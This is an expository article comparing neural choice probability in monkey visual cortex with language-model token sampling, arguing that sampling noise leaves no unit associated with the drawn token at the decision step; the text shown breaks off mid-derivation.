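# Why token sampling noise produces no unit–choice covariation at the decision token

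## What is choice probability, and how does a language model choose a token?

Neuroscientists use choice probability to measure how closely one neuron's activity goes with an animal's decisions when the stimulus stays the same. An experimenter presents the same stimulus many times, records the neuron's activity and the animal's choice each time, and checks whether the neuron tended to be more active before one choice than before the other. A value of 0.5 means no association, and 1 means the neuron was more active on every trial ending in the first choice than on any trial ending in the second.

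A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the same prompt a hundred times, it may answer "left" sixty times and "right" forty. An experimenter can read every number inside the network on each run, and so can measure the choice probability of any internal quantity. At the step that produces the answer, this choice probability is always 0.5, however much the quantity contributes to the answer, because the runs differ only in a random draw made after the network has finished computing.

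### Why hold the stimulus fixed?

Much of what physiologists know about sensory neurons comes from varying the stimulus. Suppose a neuron fires strongly when dots on a screen drift right and weakly when they drift left, and a monkey earns juice for looking in the direction of the drift. The neuron's firing and the monkey's choice will be correlated across trials because both depend on the stimulus. The same would be true of any neuron sensitive to the direction of motion, even one that did not contribute to the monkey's decision.

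Holding the stimulus fixed removes this common cause. If the motion is faint enough, the monkey's answer varies from one presentation to the next, and so does the number of times the neuron fires. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, reasoned that if the judgement is based on the neuron's signals, variability in those signals should show up as variability in the judgement. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, put the same idea in terms of information, saying that a neuron has a choice-related signal when its activity carries information about the choice beyond what it carries about the stimulus.

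### The measure, worked by hand

For example, a monkey might see the same faint stimulus six times while we record a neuron that prefers rightward motion. On the three trials where the monkey chose right, the neuron fired 15, 12 and 9 times. On the three where it chose left, the neuron fired 11, 9 and 8 times. Pairing each right trial with each left trial gives nine pairs. The choice probability is the fraction of pairs in which the neuron fired more on the right trial, with a tie counted as half. The 15 and the 12 are each higher than all three left-trial counts, which gives 6. The 9 is higher than the 8, equal to the 9 and lower than the 11, which adds 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the choice probability is 0.83.

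In general, let X be the neuron's activity on a random trial ending in choice A and Y its activity on a random trial ending in choice B. Then

CP = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y).

Chicharro and colleagues write the definition as an integral over the two distributions of activity. They leave out the second term, which is zero for a continuous quantity. The term matters for spike counts, which are whole numbers and often tie.

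The same number is the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection theory. Suppose an observer sees only the spike counts and guesses "right" whenever the count reaches some criterion. Each criterion gives one point on the curve, whose horizontal coordinate is the fraction of left-choice trials that reach the criterion and whose vertical coordinate is the fraction of right-choice trials that do. No trial reaches a criterion of 16, so the curve starts at (0, 0). At 12, two of the three right-choice trials qualify and no left-choice trial does, giving (0, ⅔). At 11 the point is (⅓, ⅔), at 9 it is (⅔, 1), and at 8 every trial qualifies, so the curve ends at (1, 1). The area under the line joining these points is 15/18, or 0.83.

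Choice probability depends only on the order of the values, so doubling every spike count or adding ten to each does not change it. Swapping the two choices turns 0.83 into 0.17, so a value below one half means the neuron was more active before the other choice.

Six trials prove very little, however. There are twenty ways to pick which three of the six counts go with "right", and three of them give a choice probability of 0.83 or higher, so chance alone would produce a value that high 15% of the time. Chicharro and colleagues give an approximate standard error of 1/√(12·K·p·(1−p)), where K is the number of trials and p is the fraction that end in one of the choices. This is 0.24 for six evenly split trials and 0.04 for two hundred. An uneven split increases the standard error, which is about 0.18 for thirty trials that divide nine to one. This is why experimenters want stimuli near the animal's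 threshold, where both answers come up often.

### The moving-dot experiments

Britten and colleagues recorded from 299 neurons in area MT of four macaque monkeys. Most cells in MT, a region of visual cortex, respond best to motion in one direction. On each trial the monkey held its gaze on a small spot for 300 milliseconds, then kept it there while viewing a patch of dots for two seconds. A set proportion of the dots, called the coherence, moved together, while the rest appeared at random positions. Two targets then lit up, one on either side, and the monkey reported the direction of motion by looking at one of them. The experimenters fitted the patch to the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual scene it responds to, and ran the motion either in the neuron's preferred direction or in the opposite, "null" direction. At zero coherence there was no net motion, and an arbitrary rule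 decided which answer earned the reward.

One of the neurons more strongly associated with choice had choice probabilities of 0.57 for weak motion in its preferred direction, 0.78 for zero coherence and 0.75 for weak motion in the null direction. This neuron was not typical, as the mean over 2,668 combinations of neuron and stimulus was near 0.55. At that mean, an observer who saw only a neuron's firing on two trials, one ending in each choice, would correctly tell which was which about 55 times in 100. The average neuron fired about 7% more on trials that ended in a choice of its preferred direction.

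Britten and colleagues used a permutation test to find out whether chance could produce such values. They randomly shuffled the choices among the trials, which breaks any link between firing and choice but preserves the firing rates and the number of choices of each kind, and then recalculated the choice probability. They repeated this 2,000 times to find the range of values expected when no link exists, and counted a real value as significant if it fell outside the central 95% of that range. Between 25% and 30% of the neurons had significant values, depending on the direction of motion, and 195 of the 229 significant values were above 0.5. When they pooled the data from all neurons, the choice probability was 0.557 for preferred motion, 0.553 for zero coherence and 0.534 for null motion, and each differed significantly from 0.5 (P < 0.0005).

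The evidence comes more from the population than from any single neuron. Britten and colleagues found that an estimate for one neuron becomes reliable only with roughly 100 trials of each choice, and even then the standard error of 0.04 is nearly as large as the average effect of 0.05. Still, the neurons do seem to differ from one another. Across neurons, the values computed from even-numbered trials correlated at about 0.5 with those computed from odd-numbered trials.

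A stronger stimulus changes both a neuron's firing and the choices, so pooling raw firing rates across stimuli would bring back the confound that choice probability is meant to remove. Britten and colleagues therefore rescaled the firing within each stimulus condition by its mean and standard deviation before combining conditions. They took choice probability to be independent of motion strength. Chicharro and colleagues reanalyzed the same recordings and found that this is only approximately true, so a choice probability is, strictly, specific to one neuron and one stimulus. Among 107 neurons with enough data, the 74 whose average choice probability was above one half had higher choice probabilities for stimuli that drew mostly one answer than for ambiguous ones. The other 33 showed no significant change.

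### The control with identical dots

At first, presentations with the same coherence and direction used different random dots, so some happened to contain slightly more motion in the neuron's preferred direction than others. That extra motion would increase the neuron's firing and also make the monkey more likely to choose the preferred direction. These chance differences in the dots might have produced the whole association between firing and choice.

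Britten and colleagues checked this by showing dots in the same places at the same moments on every trial of a given condition. They recorded 43 neurons this way in two of the monkeys and compared them with 108 neurons from the same animals, recorded with dots that varied between trials. Both groups had choice probabilities significantly above one half, and the groups did not differ significantly. A comparison between different neurons could hide a small effect, so they also recorded 24 neurons in a third monkey with both kinds of trial, interleaved at zero coherence. Both averages again exceeded one half, and the difference was not significant (P = 0.68).

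With 24 neurons, Britten and colleagues could have missed a small contribution from the dots, and they acknowledge this. But the association persisted when nothing on the screen varied, so its source had to lie within the animal. Small eye movements are one candidate, since they shift the image on the retina, though the experimenters aborted trials with large ones. They also point out that if a monkey's eyes followed the motion, the image would move more slowly on the retina, which would weaken the neuron's response and lower the choice probability.

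Two further experiments suggest that a general rise in alertness does not fully explain the association. When the experimenters moved the patch off the receptive field, the association vanished in a sample of 33 neurons, and the average choice probability dropped slightly below one half. When they turned the axis of motion by about 90 degrees, so that the neuron's firing carried little information about the direction to be judged, the association shrank in 45 neurons but did not disappear. Britten and colleagues concluded that the neurons contribute to the decision, though the source of choice probability in brains is still disputed.

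*A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* reports a mean choice probability of 0.54 on blank-screen trials for neurons in the monkey's lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The effect is about as large as in MT, even though there was no stimulus that could vary between trials.

### One step of text generation

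A language model's "stimulus" is its prompt. A program first splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The steps after that are the same for every token the model produces. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the equations for them.

The network first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3, a model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. For each position, a layer takes a weighted sum of the vectors at that position and earlier ones, using weights computed from the vectors. This operation is called attention. The layer then does further arithmetic at each position separately. A token can therefore affect the vectors at its own position and later ones, but not at earlier ones. One run through all the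 layers is called a forward pass.

At the end of the pass, the vector at the last position holds what the network will use to predict the next token. Multiplying it by a matrix of learned weights, and adding a learned constant for each token, gives one score for every entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be negative and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the temperature, a positive number that the user sets, then

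pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

Krishnamurthy gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After the prompt "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives the middle row of the table. The other two rows follow from the same formula. They differ slightly from the paper's printed figures, which do not match its own equation.

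| Temperature | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.659 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.304 | 0.194 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest logit, and in the limit of zero temperature the model always picks that token. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The logits are the same in all three rows because the division by τ happens after the network has produced them. *Transformer Explainer* (2024), an interactive teaching tool, has a temperature slider that shows how the probabilities change.

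The sampler is the procedure that turns logits into probabilities and draws a token. A simple way to draw one is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and use a random number generator to pick a point. At temperature 1, a point below 0.659 yields "cat", one between 0.659 and 0.901 yields "ball", and anything higher yields "car". Many samplers discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds p.

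The program appends the new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. If the draw gave "cat", the next forward pass has "The dog chased cat" as its input. The loop continues until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. In nanoGPT, a small open-source model whose code Krishnamurthy uses as an illustration, the loop is a few lines of code that compute the logits, divide them by the temperature, optionally drop all but the top k, apply softmax, draw a token, and append it to the text.

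In practice, the program stores the intermediate results for the existing text, so each pass does new work only for the latest token. This works because later tokens cannot affect the vectors at earlier positions. The store, called the key-value cache, saves time and does not otherwise change the calculation described above.

### What counts as a trial, a unit and a decision

Suppose a prompt describes an ambiguous scene of moving dots and asks the model to say which way they moved with the single word "left" or "right". Suppose also that each word is one token and that the answer is the first thing the model writes. A trial is one run on this prompt with a fresh random draw, and it corresponds to one presentation of the same dots to a monkey. The decision token is the token the sampler draws, and the decision step is the forward pass that produces the logits for that draw.

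The odds of "left" against "right" are exp((z_left − z_right)/τ), regardless of the other tokens' logits. At temperature 1, a logit difference of 0.4 gives odds of about 1.5 to 1, or roughly sixty "left" answers to forty "right". A good estimate of choice probability requires a nearly even split, so an experimenter can reword the prompt until the two logits are close, much as Britten and colleagues tuned coherence. The sampler will occasionally draw some other token, and the experimenter can exclude that trial, just as the monkey experiments excluded trials on which the animal broke fixation.

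In a language model, a unit is any internal quantity that one can record: a single artificial neuron, one entry of a layer's output vector, or a feature computed from many such entries. Neuroscientists also use the word loosely. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) recorded 621,733 units in 139 mice, of which 75,708 met their standard for a well-isolated single neuron, while others could mix the spikes of several cells. A language model unit's value on each trial is a number, so the definition of choice probability applies unchanged. One compares every value from the "left" trials with every value from the "right" trials and counts ties as half.

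The timing of the recording also matters. At the decision step, the input is only the prompt, so the units available to record are those at the prompt's positions, in every layer. The decision token gets a vector only on the next pass, when the network first processes it as input, so a recording from that pass measures activity after the network has received the choice.

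## Why is no unit associated with the token that is drawn?

The network computes each unit's value at the decision step from the prompt and a fixed set of learned weights, so the value is the same every time an experimenter runs that prompt. Only the sampler's random number differs between runs, and no unit depends on that number. Each unit therefore has the same value on trials where the sampler draws "left" as on trials where it draws "right".

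### The argument in symbols

Let x be the prompt, h(x) the values of all the units, z(x) the logits, u the random number and f the sampler. The token T comes at the end of a chain:

x → h(x) → z(x) → T = f(z(x), u).

All the randomness comes from u. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation with a causal model of this form. One function, representing the network, maps the text so far to a probability for each token. Another, representing the sampler, maps those probabilities and an independent noise value to a token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) includes the network's internal vectors in a similar model and points out that the noise values account for all the randomness in the text.

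When x is fixed, any given unit's value h is the same constant c on every trial. Let D be 1 when the token is "left" and 0 when it is "right". The covariance between the unit and the choice is E[hD] − E[h]E[D], where E is the average over trials. Both terms equal c·E[D], so the covariance is zero.

Zero covariance rules out only a straight-line relationship. Mutual information covers relationships of every kind, because it measures how much our uncertainty about one quantity falls when we learn another. If "left" has probability 0.69 and "right" 0.31, the uncertainty about the token is 0.89 bits, a little less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The unit equals c on every trial, so reading it leaves the uncertainty at 0.89 bits, and the mutual information is zero.

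The chain also holds when the prompt varies between trials. The units and logits then vary too, and a unit may well be associated with the token. But among trials with identical logits, the token depends only on u, so the unit's value does not help to predict it. Any association between a unit and the token drawn at that step must therefore pass through the logits. Repeating a single prompt keeps the logits constant, which removes the association.

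### Two ways to draw a token

Inverse-CDF sampling, described in the previous section, lays the token probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. With the tokens numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the running total Fⱼ, which is the sum of the first j probabilities, with F₀ = 0. The sampler draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and returns the first token whose running total is at least u, which is token j when u falls between Fⱼ₋₁ and Fⱼ. The length of that interval is pⱼ, the probability assigned to token j, so the sampler returns token j with probability pⱼ.

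Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the modelling is finished by this stage. The network sets the lengths of the intervals, and u is a uniform random number that carries no information about language.

The other method is Gumbel-max sampling. According to Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, most modern inference engines (the software that runs trained models) use it because it is more efficient on graphics processors. The sampler draws a separate uniform number uᵢ for each token and converts it to

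Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ),

which follows a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It then adds Gᵢ to zᵢ/τ and returns the token with the highest total.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "left" and 1.2 for "right", and the temperature is 1. If the uniform draws are 0.30 for "left" and 0.80 for "right", the noise terms are −0.19 and 1.50. The totals are 1.81 and 2.70, so the sampler returns "right". If the draws are swapped and the logits stay the same, the totals are 3.50 and 1.01, so the sampler returns "left".

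It may not be obvious that this procedure gives the softmax probabilities. Write sᵢ for zᵢ/τ. The total for token i is at most t with probability exp(−e^(sᵢ)·e^(−t)). For token i to win with a total of t, every other total must be below t. Multiplying the probability density of token i's total by the probabilities that the others fall below it gives

e^(sᵢ) · e^(−t) · exp(−S·e^(−t)), where S = Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

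Integrating over all values of t gives e^(sᵢ)/S, which is the softmax formula.

The two samplers may return different tokens on a given trial, but they return each token with the same probability. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the exact mechanism matters only for counterfactual questions, such as what a given sentence would have been if someone had altered the network before it generated the sentence. Choice probability measures correlation, so either sampler is adequate.

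Gumbel-max sampling also provides a counterpart to the continuous quantity behind a choice that neuroscientists often assume. With two possible tokens, the sampler returns "left" whenever

d = (z_left − z_right)/τ + G_left − G_right

is above zero. Chicharro and colleagues define choice correlation as the correlation between a neuron's activity and a quantity like d, which a threshold turns into a choice. In the language model, the first term of d is 0.8 on every trial. All the variation comes from the two noise terms, and no unit depends on either.

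A program can add noise to some logits before it has computed others. *FlashSampling* (2026) describes one that splits the vocabulary into chunks. Separate parts of a graphics processor add noise to the logits in each chunk and keep the highest total, and a final step compares these totals. The argument still holds, because the noise does not affect the value of any logit or any earlier unit.

In practice, u comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the logits can work out the token. Karvonen and colleagues use this to check whether a company is running the model it claims to run. A verifier repeats the calculation with the same seed, and more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. The generator's state therefore contains information about which token will be drawn, but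 the network receives none of it.

### A thousand runs of one prompt

Suppose the model can only answer "left" or "right", with the same logits of 2.0 and 1.2. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. Suppose also that 1,000 runs produce 690 "left" answers and 310 "right" answers, and that a recorded unit has a value of 3.7 in every run.

There are 690 × 310 = 213,900 pairs of a "left" trial and a "right" trial, and the unit's value is 3.7 on both trials in every pair. The value is never higher on the "left" trial and always ties, so the choice probability is 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5.

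A real set of 1,000 runs would rarely split exactly 690 to 310, since the number of "left" answers has a standard deviation of about 15. Any split with at least one answer of each kind, such as 672 to 328, would also give 0.5.

At temperature 0.5, the sampler divides the logits by 0.5 to get 4.0 and 2.4, and the probabilities become 0.83 and 0.17. The unit's activation is still 3.7, because the network computes it before the sampler applies the temperature. All of the pairs, now about 830 × 170 = 141,100, are ties, so the choice probability is still 0.5.

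The ROC curve gives the same result. Because the value is 3.7 on every trial, the curve has only two points, (0, 0) for criteria above 3.7 and (1, 1) for criteria of 3.7 or less. The area under the straight line between them is 0.5. Namdar, Haider and Khalvati (2021), in *A Modified AUC for Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, find the same area for a classifier that gives every case an identical score, however many cases there are.

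### Ties, undefined correlations and a test with no spread

Other measures of association do not all give a usable answer for a unit that never changes.

| Measure | Result for a unit that always reads 3.7 |
|---|---|
| Choice probability, ties counting one half | 0.5 |
| Choice probability, strict "larger than" | 0 |
| Covariance | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits |
| Correlation coefficient | undefined (0/0) |

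The choice probability of 0.5 depends on counting each tie as one half. If we counted only strictly larger values, it would be 0, which normally means the unit was lower on every "left" trial than on any "right" trial. Swapping the two choices should then turn 0 into 1, but a constant unit would still give 0. Counting ties as one half avoids this contradiction because the values for the two directions always add up to 1. This convention is standard in other fields that use ROC curves. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, for example, uses it to score predictions about genetic variants.

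Ties can matter in recordings from animals too. Britten and colleagues found that choice probability fell to 0.5 for neurons that fired fewer than one or two times per trial. They were unsure why, but suspected that the measure becomes unreliable at such low counts. Ties may be part of the explanation. If a neuron is silent on 90% of the trials ending in each choice, at least 81% of the pairs are ties, and the choice probability must lie between about 0.40 and 0.60. A language model's unit at the decision step is the extreme case, in which every pair is a tie.

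Some analysts break ties at random instead. *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* describes a procedure that adds a tiny random number to each tied value, computes the result, then repeats this and pools the estimates. For our constant unit, a single round would give a choice probability that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. All of that variation would come from the numbers the analyst added. An experimenter who screened 10,000 such units this way with a 5% significance test would find about 500 of them significant.

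The correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The unit's standard deviation is zero, so the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Pearson correlation function in SciPy, a scientific computing library, issues a warning for constant data and returns "not a number". It also issues a warning when data are nearly constant, because tiny rounding errors in subtracting the mean can then make the result inaccurate. Choice correlation is undefined for the same reason, since the unit's variance appears in its denominator. Although the covariance is zero, it would be a mistake to record the correlation as zero.

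The permutation test that Britten and colleagues used cannot detect an association either. Shuffling the choices among the 1,000 trials changes which trials are labeled "left" and "right", but every trial still has a unit value of 3.7. All 2,000 shuffles therefore give exactly 0.5, the same as the original data.

The language model unit's choice probability of 0.5 is therefore exact, and two trials, one with each answer, are enough to obtain it. If a neuron's measured choice probability is 0.50, its true value might be 0.48 or 0.53, and more trials would narrow the estimate. The approximate standard error from the previous section would be 0.02 for 1,000 trials split 690 to 310, but it applies only to quantities that vary from trial to trial. The unit's activity does not vary, so the real standard error is zero, and an experimenter who knows that the calculation is deterministic does not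 need to run the experiment.

### Which quantities does the result cover?

The argument applies to a unit in any layer. A unit in the last layer affects the logits more directly than one in the first, but both activations are fixed functions of the prompt.

Combining units does not produce an association either, because any function of constant activations, however complicated, is also constant. If an experimenter trains a deterministic classifier to predict the token from every activation in the network, using many runs of the same prompt, the classifier receives the same input each time and so makes the same prediction. Its most accurate option is to predict "left" every time, which is right 69% of the time and requires knowing only how often each token is drawn.

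The same goes for features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Researchers use these numbers, called features, because they are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. A feature might be active whenever the text concerns leftward motion. But the autoencoder computes it from the layer's vector, so the feature is equally active whether the model answers "left" or "right".

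Even the logits, which determine the odds of each answer, have a choice probability of 0.5, because the logit for "left" is 0.8 higher than the logit for "right" on all 1,000 trials, including the 310 on which the sampler returned "right".

Top-k and top-p sampling do not change this either. The sampler discards tokens based on their logits, which are the same on every trial, so it discards the same tokens each time. Truncation can, however, leave only one option. With top-p set to 0.6, the probability of "left" exceeds the threshold on its own, so the sampler discards "right" and every trial ends in "left". Choice probability is then undefined, as it is at zero temperature, because there are no pairs of "left" and "right" trials to compare.

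The order of the sampler's steps can determine whether a token is discarded. Aboulalaâ gives the usual order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, while Karvonen and colleagues print an algorithm that truncates first and then applies the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and the top-p threshold is 0.8. If the temperature comes first, "left" has a probability of 0.83, and the sampler discards "right". If truncation comes first, "left" has a probability of 0.69, so both tokens survive, but the unit's value is 3.7 in either order.

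### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that every trial has the same prefix, that the network's calculation is deterministic, and that the sampler makes a fresh, independent draw each time.

Even a small difference in the prefix can change the units' values. A chat program might insert the current time into the prompt, or an experimenter might pool the results from two wordings of a question. Suppose a unit's value is 3.7 for one wording, which gives "left" 69% of the time, and 2.9 for another, which gives "left" 40% of the time. With 1,000 runs of each, the pooled choice probability is 0.65. That is larger than the average Britten and colleagues found in MT, but it reflects only the difference between the two prompts, and within each wording the choice probability is 0.5. Physiologists avoid the same confound by holding the stimulus fixed. The prefix also includes any tokens the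 model has already generated, so when an answer follows several sentences of sampled reasoning, the prefix is not fixed across runs and the association can return.

The equations of a standard language model contain no random step before the sampler, so they are deterministic, meaning that identical input produces identical unit values. Some networks randomly switch off units during training, a technique called dropout, but programs normally disable it when the model generates text. One exception, covered in a later section, is that real computers can round the same calculation differently from one run to the next.

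Independence means that u is unrelated to the units. This holds automatically when the units are exactly constant, because a constant cannot be associated with anything. If the units vary even slightly, independence ensures that they can be associated with the token only through changes in the logits. If u depended on the network's activity, a unit could be associated with the token even among trials with identical logits.

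The draw must also be fresh for each run, or the choice will not vary. If an experimenter resets the generator to the same seed before each run, the sampler returns the same token every time, which leaves, say, a thousand "left" trials and no "right" trials to compare them with. Some watermarking schemes, which hide a statistical signal in generated text so that its source can be identified later, have a similar effect because they replace the random numbers with numbers computed from a secret key. *Mark My Words* (2023) compares four such sampling methods and notes that three always give the same result for a given key and prompt. One remedy it describes is to start each generation at a random position in the key's sequence of numbers, which makes the answers vary again.

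## How does this differ from noise in a brain?

Unlike a language model's units, neurons vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus is fixed. If the brain bases its decision on their spike counts, some of that variation affects the choice. Brains may also have randomness that enters after the neurons have responded, as a language model's sampler does after its units. In neuroscientists' standard model of decisions, which can include both kinds, choice probability falls towards 0.5 as the late randomness grows relative to the variation in the neurons. A language model is the limiting case, in which all the randomness is late.

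### The standard model of a perceptual decision

Suppose a monkey must judge whether dots are drifting right or left. In the standard model, each neuron's response is its average response to the stimulus plus normally distributed noise. The covariance matrix C describes this noise. Its entry Cᵢᵢ is the variance of neuron i, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of neurons i and j, which is positive when both tend to fire more than usual on the same trials.

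The brain then adds up the responses r₁, r₂ and so on, multiplying each by a weight. A neuron that prefers rightward motion might have a positive weight, and one that prefers leftward motion a negative weight. A neuron that the decision ignores has a weight of zero. Wohrer and Machens (2015), in *On the Number of Neurons and Time Scale of Integration*, also include a random number ξ with variance σ², so that the monkey chooses "right" when

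w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ + ξ > θ,

where θ is a fixed threshold. They call ξ decision noise, or pooling noise, and use it to represent every influence on the choice from outside the sensory neurons.

Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues (2013), in *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability*, derived the relationship between choice probability, the weights and the covariances. Haefner (2018), in *A note on choice and detect probabilities*, gives a simple approximation. When the two choices are equally common,

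CP ≈ 1/2 + (√2/π) × choice correlation.

The constant √2/π is about 0.45. The choice correlation is the correlation between a neuron's response and the quantity that the brain compares with the threshold. Here, that quantity includes ξ.

Wohrer and Machens give the variances and covariances needed to calculate it. Neuron i's covariance with the weighted sum is the total of Cᵢⱼwⱼ over every neuron j, written (Cw)ᵢ. The decision noise is independent of the neurons, so it adds nothing to this covariance. The variance of the weighted sum is the total of wᵢCᵢⱼwⱼ over every pair of neurons, written wᵀCw, and the decision noise increases it to wᵀCw + σ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

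choice correlation = (Cw)ᵢ / √(Cᵢᵢ(wᵀCw + σ²)).

Since σ² appears only in the denominator, decision noise reduces the choice correlation of every neuron by the same factor.

### A hundred neurons with shared noise

For example, if 100 neurons each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1/100, and every pair has a correlation of 0.03, then (Cw)ᵢ is (1 + 99 × 0.03)/100, or about 0.04. wᵀCw has the same value. Without decision noise, the choice correlation is 0.04/√0.04 = 0.20, and the choice probability is 0.590.

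Most of this comes from noise that the neurons share. If the hundred neurons were independent, the choice correlation would be only 0.10. With 10,000 independent neurons it would be 0.01, because each would make up a tiny part of the sum, but with pairwise correlations of 0.03 it would still be 0.17. Even a neuron with a weight of zero would have a choice probability of about 0.57 if it shared the noise of the original hundred.

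We can now add decision noise to the original example.

| Decision noise variance, as a multiple of wᵀCw | Choice correlation | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.564 |
| 9 | 0.063 | 0.528 |
| 99 | 0.020 | 0.509 |

The neurons and their weights are the same in every row, so a given change in one neuron's response always moves the sum by the same amount. The choice probability falls because that shift in the sum decides the outcome less often.

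Small effects also take more trials to detect. Using the approximate standard error given earlier, the difference between 0.590 and 0.5 would equal two standard errors after about 165 evenly split trials. With nine times as much decision noise as pooled neural noise, reaching two standard errors would take about 1,650.

When one choice is more common than the other, Haefner multiplies the choice correlation by another factor. If p is the fraction of trials ending in one choice, and q is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies, the factor is exp(−q²/2)/(4p(1−p)). This equals 1 for an even split, 1.03 when p is 0.69 and 1.22 when p is 0.9. A choice probability of 0.590 at an even split would therefore become 0.610 at a nine-to-one split. In Haefner's simulations, the approximation was off by less than 0.5% for p up to 0.9. The factor would explain why Chicharro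 and colleagues found higher choice probabilities for stimuli that drew mostly one answer. It has no effect when the choice correlation is zero, however uneven the split.

### Why did Shadlen and colleagues add pooling noise?

Neuroscientists introduced pooling noise because monkeys seemed to perform worse than their neurons should allow. Single neurons often detect small changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome point out in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance* that this is puzzling, because averaging many neurons should cancel much of their noise and let the observer do considerably better than any one of them.

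Shared noise is part of the answer, since averaging cannot remove it. In the simulations described in *Integrating Visual Motion Responses from Neurons in Cortical Area MT* (1992), correlations between neurons limited performance however large the pool was. But under most assumptions, the simulated observer still soon became more sensitive than the monkeys as the pool grew. The individual neurons were so sensitive that pooling them could match the monkeys' behavior only if there was further noise that the recordings had not captured.

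Shadlen, Britten and colleagues (1996), in *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses*, simulated decisions by pooling neuronal responses and tried to match both the monkeys' accuracy and the choice probabilities at once. The simulations matched best with pools of at least 100 weakly correlated neurons and some noise added after pooling.

A simplified version shows why the added noise helps with both. Suppose the brain averages 100 neurons, each with a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The average has a variance of 0.109 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the monkey would be about three times as sensitive as a single neuron. The formula gives each neuron a choice correlation of 0.33 and a choice probability of 0.65. The predicted sensitivity and choice probability are both too high, since the monkey was only about as sensitive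 as one neuron and the mean choice probability in MT was near 0.55.

Adding decision noise with a variance of 0.891 brings the total variance to 1 and makes the monkey exactly as sensitive as a single neuron. The choice correlation falls to 0.109, and the choice probability falls to 0.55. The added variance is about eight times that of the pooled signal but slightly less than that of one neuron, so whether it counts as a lot of noise depends on the comparison.

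This is indirect evidence for pooling noise, because nobody recorded the noise, and other assumptions could account for some of the mismatch. If the brain compares a pool of "right" neurons with a pool of "left" neurons, noise common to both pools cancels. Haefner shows that the choice probability then depends on how much more strongly neurons are correlated within a pool than between pools. With two large pools, a correlation of 0.2 within each pool and none between them gives a choice probability of 0.64. Raising the correlation between pools to 0.1 lowers the choice probability to 0.60 without any decision noise. Shadlen and colleagues assumed that neurons in opposite pools were independent, so their model produced higher choice probabilities than it would have with noise shared between pools.

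The timing of the decision also matters because, as Wohrer and Machens note, animals do not always use the whole stimulus period. If a monkey decides early in a two-second stimulus, an experimenter who counts spikes over the full two seconds will overestimate how well the neuron could have informed the decision.

Wohrer and Machens tested whether an experimenter could estimate decision noise from data. They simulated a network of 5,000 neurons, based the choices on 80 of them, and set the decision noise to 1 in the units of the stimulus. They then tried to recover these settings from 180 repetitions of each of three stimuli. The best fit was 60 neurons and a decision noise of 0.25. The true values were within one standard deviation of the estimates, but the simulation satisfied all the model's assumptions, so an error of this size suggests that decision noise would be hard to measure in a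 real brain.

### The language model as the limiting case

In a language model, the decision noise comes from the sampler, and we can calculate it exactly. The difference between the logits for "left" and "right" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's final vector, plus a constant. This difference corresponds to the sum that the brain compares with a threshold in the standard model.

Let Δ be z_left − z_right. When "left" and "right" are the only options, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z_left/τ) gives

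P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)).

A sampler that uses a single uniform random number u returns "left" when u is no greater than this probability. Taking the reciprocal of both sides, subtracting 1 and taking logarithms turns the condition into

Δ + τL ≥ 0, where L = ln((1 − u)/u).

So drawing between two tokens is the same as adding noise to the logit difference and checking whether the result is above zero. For example, if Δ is 0.8, τ is 1 and u is 0.75, then L is −1.10 and the total is −0.30, so the sampler returns "right". Comparing u with the probability of "left" (0.69) gives the same answer.

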